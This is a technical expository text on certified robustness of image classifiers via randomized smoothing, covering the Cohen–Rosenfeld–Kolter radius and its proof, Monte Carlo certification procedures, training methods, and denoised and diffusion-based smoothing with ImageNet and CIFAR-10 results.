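Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires enough randomness that changing a record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor e^β, plus a small constant γ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the top class has probability pA and the runner-up pB, an attack within the permitted size can lower the first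 to (pA − γ)/e^β at worst and raise the second to e^β·pB + γ at most. The prediction is safe if the first number is still larger, that is, if

pA > e^(2β)·pB + (1 + e^β)·γ.

This approach gave the first certified network for full-size ImageNet images. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) in front of an existing network, Inception-v3. They certified 60% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, but standard accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

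In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussians centred a distance ‖δ‖ apart, the divergence of order α is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on samples from the two Gaussians can't increase the divergence. Li and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence that could make a different class the most probable. If the divergence between the Gaussians is smaller than this, the prediction can't change.

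Both guarantees understate how robust g is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

and that no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

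The table evaluates the three formulas for two classes and σ = 0.5.

| pA | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The first radius stops growing at about 0.57σ because the privacy result for Gaussian noise holds only for β up to 1. The radius of Cohen and colleagues grows without limit as pA approaches 1. Unlimited growth is reasonable because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so f can return the same class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

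### The proof for two classes

Suppose f returns class A with probability pA > ½ on noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves the input to x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

All we know about f is pA, so the proof considers every classifier that has this probability at x and finds the one whose probability of class A falls the most when the input moves. If class A keeps its majority even under that classifier, it also keeps it under f.

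A classifier's predictions divide the input space into a region for A and a region for the other class. We need the region for A that has probability pA under the original cloud and the lowest possible probability under the moved one. For any point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points on the side away from δ have a low ratio, so including them adds much less probability after the move than before it. We therefore build the worst region by adding points in order of increasing ratio until its original probability reaches pA. This gives a half-space H, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

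No other region with the same original probability is worse than H. Let S be any such region. The part of S outside H and the part of H outside S have equal probability under the original cloud. Let t be the ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is above t outside H, so the move multiplies the probability of the first part by at least t. The ratio is at most t inside H, so the move multiplies the probability of the second part by at most t. S is therefore at least as probable as H after the move. This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

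It remains to calculate how much H loses. Measured from x in the direction of δ, the position of a noisy copy is σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The boundary must therefore lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x to give H the probability pA. After the move the position is ‖δ‖ + σZ, and the probability of H becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). That completes the proof.

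For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The formula also gives the lowest possible vote share at each distance:

| Length of the change | Lowest possible share for class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 47% |

The share for class A is one minus the base classifier's average 0-1 loss under noise, so the table also gives an upper bound on that loss. If the input moves by 0.5, for example, f returns the wrong class under noise at most 9% of the time.

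### More than two classes

With more classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument twice. The worst case for A is the half-space just described. The worst case for another class B is a half-space on the opposite side, whose probability rises the most when the cloud moves towards it. After a move of length r, A has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and B has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal when r = R, so A remains more probable than B at every shorter distance.

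Knowing pB can make the certified radius much larger. If class A has 70% of the votes and we know nothing about the rest, they might all belong to one other class, so the radius is 0.52σ. If we know that no other class has more than 10%, the radius is 0.90σ. Class A doesn't need a majority. If it has 40% and no other class has more than 10%, the radius is 0.51σ.

### In what sense the radius is tight

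For every change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB for which the change alters g's prediction. In the two-class case, this classifier is the half-space from the proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the worst-case bound depends on the base classifier only through its probability at x. A larger certificate would therefore need other information about f.

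The certified region is exactly an ℓ2 ball because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. The worst half-space can therefore face any direction, and only the Euclidean length of the change matters. No change shorter than R alters the prediction, but for any longer change, there is some classifier with the same probabilities whose prediction does change.

The certified radius R can be smaller than the distance from x to the nearest point where g changes its prediction. It is exact if f is a linear classifier with two classes. In that case g is identical to f, because a Gaussian centred on one side of the boundary has more than half its probability on that side. Cohen and colleagues show that R then equals the distance from x to the boundary for every σ.

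The small network from the earlier sections comes close to this case. It predicts the wrong class when that class's score exceeds 2.7, and the nearest point to the centre where this happens is x1 = 1.35, x2 = 0. With σ = 0.5, noise around the centre produces the wrong class about 0.35% of the time. The certified radius is therefore about 1.347, almost the full distance of 1.35. A disc of this radius doesn't cover the whole square that the deterministic methods tried to certify, because the corners are 1.41 from the centre.

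For other base classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose inputs lie on a line, σ = 1, and f returns "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At 0, "cat" gets about 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But "dog" gets its highest share at 0, where the noise is centred on the "dog" interval, so the smoothed classifier returns "cat" at every point on the line and its true radius is infinite.

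### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the radius from the fact that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz, where p(x) is the probability that f returns a given class on noisy copies of x. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that the same property holds when p(x) is replaced by the average under noise of any function with values between 0 and 1.

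If the input moves by r, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by at most r/σ. The gap therefore can't close until 2r/σ equals the original gap, which happens at the certified radius, r = R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the gap starts at 4.65 and shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, which again gives R ≈ 1.16.

In this proof too, the extreme case is a half-space, which gives p(x) the steepest slope possible for any classifier with the same p at x. That slope is greatest when p is ½ and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ rescales p so that the steepest possible slope is 1/σ everywhere. A Lipschitz bound on p itself would have to use the slope at p = ½ along the whole path, so it could never certify a radius larger than a fixed multiple of σ, however large the majority.

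### Where the proof breaks if some votes are discarded

The proof compares the probability of one fixed region under two clouds of noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the radius can be wrong if a system discards some copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and counts votes only among the rest. If it discards nine out of ten copies and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the region for that class has a probability of only 0.09. The share of discarded copies can also change as the input moves.

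In their example, inputs lie on a line and σ = 1. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1, labels those further left "0" and labels those further right "1". At −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the error. Label 0 then has probability 18.4% and label 1 has probability 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1.

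Khilji and colleagues found the same failure in a published system that filters votes by confidence. Its predictions changed inside the supposedly safe radius. The ordinary formula remains valid if the set of copies the system keeps is convex.

### First results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on noisy images, used it as their base classifier, and certified 500 images from the ImageNet validation set. The table shows the best noise level at each radius.

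| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The summary table in the paper gives σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. This appears to be a mistake, because the detailed results show no certified images at that radius for σ = 0.50.)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so a change of length 1.0 could alter one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. Even 12% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but the guarantee lowers standard accuracy considerably. No other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

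These radii aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ radii in earlier sections. Changing every coordinate of a full-size image by 1/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.52, so a certificate at radius 0.5 or 1.0 doesn't cover that change.

### Comparison with the linear-programming bound on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 images are small enough for other certified methods, and Wong and colleagues had also trained networks on an ℓ2 version of their linear-programming bound. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the largest publicly available one, a small residual network trained at three radii. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii when its base classifier had the same small architecture, and at every radius when the base classifier was a larger residual network.

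Size doesn't explain the result for the small architecture, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the strong penalty on the weights that left much of Wong and colleagues' networks unused. A network trained for smoothing only has to classify noisy images correctly, and it can use all its weights to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect because the two methods also differ in their bounds and training.

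In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, with a 110-layer residual network, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of the test images at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Standard accuracy was 77% for the result at radius 0.25 and 66% for the result at 0.5.

The bound of Wong and colleagues is certain and applies to a network that runs once per prediction. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, had to estimate pA, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large base network. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

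## Estimating the certified radius by sampling

The radius formula depends on pA, the top class's share of the votes under noise. If the base classifier f returns that class on one side of a flat boundary, Φ gives pA directly. But a neural network divides the input space into very many irregular regions, and nobody has a practical way to add up the Gaussian probability over all the regions that belong to one class. Running f on random noisy copies of the input is easy, so Cohen and colleagues estimate pA from a sample. They give two procedures: PREDICT, which estimates only the smoothed classifier's prediction, and CERTIFY, which also finds a radius. Each may fail with probability at most α, usually set to 0.001.

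### PREDICT

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two most frequent classes. It then computes the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each of these votes were equally likely to go to either class. If this probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes between the two classes, it returns the leader at 67 to 33 and abstains at 66 to 34.

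PREDICT returns a class other than g(x), the smoothed classifier's true prediction, with probability at most α. The table shows its results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With more copies, PREDICT abstains less often but gives few additional correct answers, because g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstains at n = 100.

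### CERTIFY

CERTIFY needs a lower bound on pA, which it finds in four steps:

- Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess.
- Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
- Compute a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α.
- If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY uses fresh copies for the second count because choosing the leading class and estimating its probability from the same votes would tend to overestimate that probability. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly ½. The bound for each class exceeds ½ with probability up to α, so if the class is chosen after the votes are counted, its bound can exceed ½ with probability up to 2α. If the guess from the first 100 copies is wrong, the second count will usually be too low and CERTIFY will abstain.

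The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for proportions. This lower bound is the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. In the running example with σ = 0.5, the classifier would assign the wrong class to about 350 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound on pA is then about 0.9959, which gives a radius of about 1.32, compared with 1.347 from the exact pA.

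CERTIFY sets the runner-up's probability pB to 1 minus the bound on pA instead of estimating it, as if all the other votes went to one class. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth. But it prevents CERTIFY from certifying a class with less than half the votes, although the radius formula allows this.

### What a failure probability of 0.001 means

For one input, α limits how often the random noise causes CERTIFY to return a false certificate. If we ran CERTIFY many times on the same image with new noise, at most about one run in 1,000 would return a class and radius that are false for g. α is not an attacker's chance of success. A particular certificate is either true or false, and Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the confidence level guarantees nothing about an individual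 estimate after the fact. Running CERTIFY ten times and keeping the largest radius would break the guarantee, because each run is another chance to fail.

For a whole test set, some of the certificates may be false. If g were robust on none of 10,000 images, CERTIFY could still certify about ten of them on average. The reported figure is therefore only an approximate certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. If CERTIFY returns the correct class and a large enough radius for a share a of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

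(a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With α = ρ = 0.001, this correction lowers their 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0% and their 61% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 60.8%. They considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures.

### The cap on the radius

Even if f returns the same class everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite, CERTIFY can only return a limited radius. If the true probability is pA, all n votes agree with probability pA^n. The lower bound is the value at which this equals α, which is α^(1/n). The largest possible radius is therefore

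σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on pA is 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ. The table shows how slowly the cap grows and what radius CERTIFY returns when 99% of the votes agree.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree (the cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.31σ | 4.35σ |

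Each tenfold increase in n divides the unproven remainder, 1 − α^(1/n), by about ten. At the larger sample sizes, this raises the cap by only about half a σ, because the tail of a Gaussian shrinks so fast. Doubling the cap from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. For an image with 99% agreement, going from 10,000 copies to a million adds only 0.1σ to the certified radius.

The cap explains why certified accuracy falls gradually with the radius and then drops to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the cap is 1.91, and Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, and certified accuracy was 25% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0. Images with unanimous votes all get the same radius, though some may be robust well beyond it.

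Voráček points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is too cautious here. When pA is above α^(1/n), the bound never exceeds pA, so the permitted failure probability goes unused. He uses it by including a random number W between 0 and 1 in the calculation, which changes the bound for unanimous votes to (α/W)^(1/n). This gives the best possible confidence interval for the problem and makes the sudden drop more gradual. The gain is small for most images, since with n = 100,000 and W = ½ the cap rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

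A much smaller α also changes the cap only slightly. To be 99.9% sure that the certificates for 10,000 images are all true, we can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each image. The cap then falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

### Forcing the classifier to abstain

The certificate covers g, but a deployed system has to run PREDICT, which can abstain on inputs inside the certified radius. An attacker can look for a change to the input that brings the top class's share close to ½. g's prediction stays the same, but PREDICT can no longer separate the two leading classes.

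In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, but a change of length 1.0 can lower the top class's share to 63%. PREDICT needs 67 votes out of 100 copies to return a class, so it abstains nearly 80% of the time. At length 1.15 the share is 51%, and PREDICT usually abstains even with 10,000 copies. The attacker can therefore make PREDICT abstain, but the chance of a wrong answer stays below α.

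Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. Requiring the top class to keep a share of at least 60%, for example, reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.04. With 1,000 noisy copies, PREDICT would then almost never abstain within the smaller radius.

### The cost, and savings that keep the guarantee

PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image, while CERTIFY took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at CERTIFY's speed would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

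Many images don't need 100,000 copies. A radius of σ requires pA to be at least 0.84, and 40 unanimous votes are enough to prove this. But stopping as soon as the votes look good enough, or drawing more copies after a disappointing result, invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because every look at the votes is another chance to be misled.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain pA at once, so the procedure can stop at any time. One construction updates the interval only when the number of copies is a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2^k copies. These probabilities add up to α. Voráček proves that the procedure then needs the fewest copies possible, up to a constant factor, to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius.

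Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared another of Voráček's confidence sequences with ordinary sampling. The sequence reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point.

### Replacing the samples with an approximation

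Lin and colleagues' own method runs the network once and computes the derivatives of the network's features with respect to the input. It uses these derivatives to approximate how noise would spread the logits, then replaces this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes very little time, and the usual confidence bound turns them into a radius.

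The time per image falls to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. For one small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it falls from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The confidence bound now covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise, although Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as preserved. They prove that the Dirichlet approximation is close when the logits vary little, but they don't subtract the remaining error from pA. Their derivation also assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

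Their own CIFAR-10 results suggest that the error is very large. These are the certified accuracies for networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

A radius of 1.0 requires pA to be at least 0.977. If three quarters of the images met this condition, ordinary sampling would have certified all but the few very close to the threshold. It certified none, so the approximation must greatly overestimate pA. The reported radii are therefore not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

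### Guarantees that hold on average

Two other methods still give a proven guarantee, but it holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. Both use conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the errors measured on held-out examples from the same distribution as future inputs.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduces ProxC, which replaces the certificate with a threshold on the network's score for one noisy copy of the image. ProxC first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then picks the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves those that failed certification, with an allowance for attacks. At test time it uses 50 noisy copies to choose the class and one to decide whether to approve it. The smoothing certificate uses 2,000 in the same experiments.

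ProxC guarantees that, on average, it approves a prediction changed by an attack on at most 5% of inputs. The rate can be higher for a particular class, and the guarantee fails if the clean inputs come from a different distribution. ProxC also certifies less as the radius grows. On ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network, its certified accuracy was 48.5% at radius 0.14 and 28.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 56.1% and 47.6% for smoothing. At radius 0.14, running the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an input recovers the lost certificates, but it reduces the average number of runs only from 2,000 to 829, and the 5% allowance still applies.

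Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They then use calibration to choose how much to subtract from the surrogate's top probability. If that probability is 0.99 and they subtract 0.02, the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.97), or about 0.94. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs of the classifier, with certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. Preparing the training data takes so much sampling that the method saves computation only after about 100,000 inputs.

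Here the failure probability is an average over calibration sets and inputs drawn from the same distribution, so it does not apply to an input chosen by an attacker. The certificate also describes how g behaves near the image, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. On an ordinary image with a positive radius, g and the surrogate agree with high probability, but the proof does not rule out that a small change to that image could fool the surrogate.

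## Choosing the noise and training the base classifier

The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), depends on the noise level σ and on pA, the top class's share of the votes under noise. Training the base classifier raises pA but leaves the formula unchanged. In the deterministic families, training also changes how tight the bound is, for example by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs. With smoothing, a poorly chosen training loss can lower certified accuracy, but it can't make the certificates less reliable, because CERTIFY estimates pA from the trained network.

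### Why ordinary classifiers certify so little

Gaussian noise in high dimensions is almost never close to its mean. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14 and is almost never shorter than 13. Cohen and colleagues point out that natural images and their noisy copies therefore have practically no overlap. Training only on clean images gives the base classifier no examples like the noisy copies it has to classify for the vote.

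In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard 50-layer ImageNet network. This certified 4% of the images at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images.

### Four ways to train on noise

The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to add fresh noise to every training image and keep its label. If F_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class, the loss is

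average over η of −log F_y(x + η),

with the same σ as in certification.

SmoothAdv, from the 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues on adversarially trained smoothed classifiers, first moves the image to a point x′ in an ℓ2 ball where the smoothed classifier does badly. It then trains on noisy copies of x′. The attack uses PGD to maximise

−log(average over η of F_y(x′ + η)).

The attacker has to average the probabilities across noisy copies of the input before taking the logarithm. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90% on one noisy copy and 1% on another. Averaging the two losses gives 2.36, while averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of 0.79. If the attacker lowers the 1% to 0.1%, no vote changes, but the average of the losses rises to 3.51, while the loss of the averaged probabilities rises only to 0.80. An attack on the average of the losses therefore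 wastes effort on noisy copies that are already misclassified.

SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it doesn't train the network on noisy inputs.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the radius itself into the loss. Vote counts provide no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no votes. MACER therefore replaces the vote shares with average probabilities under noise, q_y for the correct class and q_B for the strongest wrong one. Its loss is

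−log q_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − Φ⁻¹(q_y) + Φ⁻¹(q_B), 0),

where λ sets the weight of the second term, which applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. The cut-off γ is necessary because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 0 and 1, which would make the gradients explode. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, so the second term vanishes once the estimated radius reaches 4σ. This is just above 3.8σ, the most that CERTIFY can return with 100,000 noisy copies.

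MACER needs no attack during training. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it trained in 118 hours, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv and 54 for plain noise training.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a simpler term to the noise-training loss:

λ · (average over η of the cross-entropy between F(x + η) and the mean prediction).

This term is small when the network gives the same confident answer for every noisy copy. Two copies per image are enough. The term doesn't depend on the label, so giving it too much weight harms accuracy. With a large λ on MNIST, networks often reached the maximum radius on every image while their accuracy fell to chance.

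Jeong and Shin compared the four methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The middle columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 hours |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 hours |
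| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 hours |

SmoothAdv is best at the largest radius but loses the most standard accuracy. With λ = 10, the consistency term still gives 36.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and lowers standard accuracy by less than one point compared with noise training.

Zhai and colleagues reported a larger average certified radius for MACER than for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 (0.556 against 0.538 at σ = 0.25). Jeong and Shin repeated the evaluation on all 10,000 test images and found the opposite order, with 0.531 for MACER and 0.544 for SmoothAdv. They traced the discrepancy in MACER's figures to the original code, which by default used only 500 consecutive test images.

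### Putting a denoiser in front

Denoised smoothing leaves the original classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it. The two together form the base classifier. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it covers this combination. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's change.

Salman, Sun and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ. One training loss was the squared distance between the denoised and clean images. Another, the stability loss, was the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and its prediction on the clean one. The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, so for commercial services that return only predictions, the researchers used other networks as stand-ins during training. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified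 accuracy from 4% to 33% with full access to the classifier and to 31% without it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. At time step t, such a model expects an input of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

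where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the right form if σ√α_t = √(1 − α_t), that is, if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The procedure finds the time step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and denoises it. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so noise with σ = 0.5, for example, becomes noise with σ = 1. The equation then gives α_t = ½, and the procedure multiplies the noisy image by about 0.71.

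To generate an image, a diffusion model takes hundreds of small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues take a single step and use the model's direct estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full process adds sharp details that can belong to another class. For one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1, a more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise raised accuracy on denoised images from the single step's 35.8% to 53.8%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

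Training on many noise levels also makes diffusion models better denoisers. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy after denoising by a model trained only at that level, and 72.3% after denoising by one trained on the full range.

### Results with diffusion models

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on clean images, without training either. The table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result at each radius.

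| Noise | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier result | Varies | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The gain is 14 points at radius 0.5, but DRT, a training method for ensembles of networks, still does better at radii of 1.5 and above. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise even a single denoising step can produce features of the wrong class.

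The classifier had also learned from more images than its competitors. To isolate the effect of the extra data, the paper compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10, one trained only on CIFAR-10 and a larger one trained first on a much bigger dataset. Each was also fine-tuned on denoised images.

| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 data only | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
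| CIFAR-10 data only, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Extra data | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Extra data, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Best earlier result, any data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.8% |

At the two smaller radii, fine-tuning helps the smaller classifier about as much as extra data does, and at radius 1.0 it helps more. Denoised images still differ from clean ones, so a classifier has to adapt to them. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) later also fine-tunes large ImageNet classifiers on denoised images, training only a small number of added weights and the last layer.

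### The trade-off set by a single σ

The ImageNet results show why no single noise level works well at every radius. With σ = 0.25, CERTIFY cannot return a radius as large as 1.0.

More noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified and lowers the share of votes needed for each radius, but it makes the image harder to recognise. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and only 69% at σ = 1, yet certified accuracy at that radius falls from 71.1% to 50.0% with the higher noise.

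Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels on each side averages every 16 pixels into one, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125 but keeps the main shapes.

Published tables usually report results for the best σ at each radius, but anyone deploying a classifier has to choose one σ before knowing how large an attack will be. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the σ giving the largest certified radius also varies greatly from image to image, which suggests choosing σ separately for each input.

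### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

In the original proof, changing the input moves the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If σ depends on the input, an attacker can change the shape as well. The earlier classifier on a line returns "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" elsewhere. With σ = 0.25 at the point 0, "dog" gets 98.5% of the votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.54. If the rule for choosing noise switches to σ = 1 at 0.01, "cat" wins there with about 54%, so the prediction changes well inside the supposedly safe radius.

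In high dimensions, a proof can allow for only small changes in σ. On a full-size ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.50 has a length of about 194 and noise with σ = 0.51 about 198, while the length varies by only about 0.35 from sample to sample. The two noise distributions hardly overlap, so we can infer almost nothing about the classifier's votes under one from its votes under the other.

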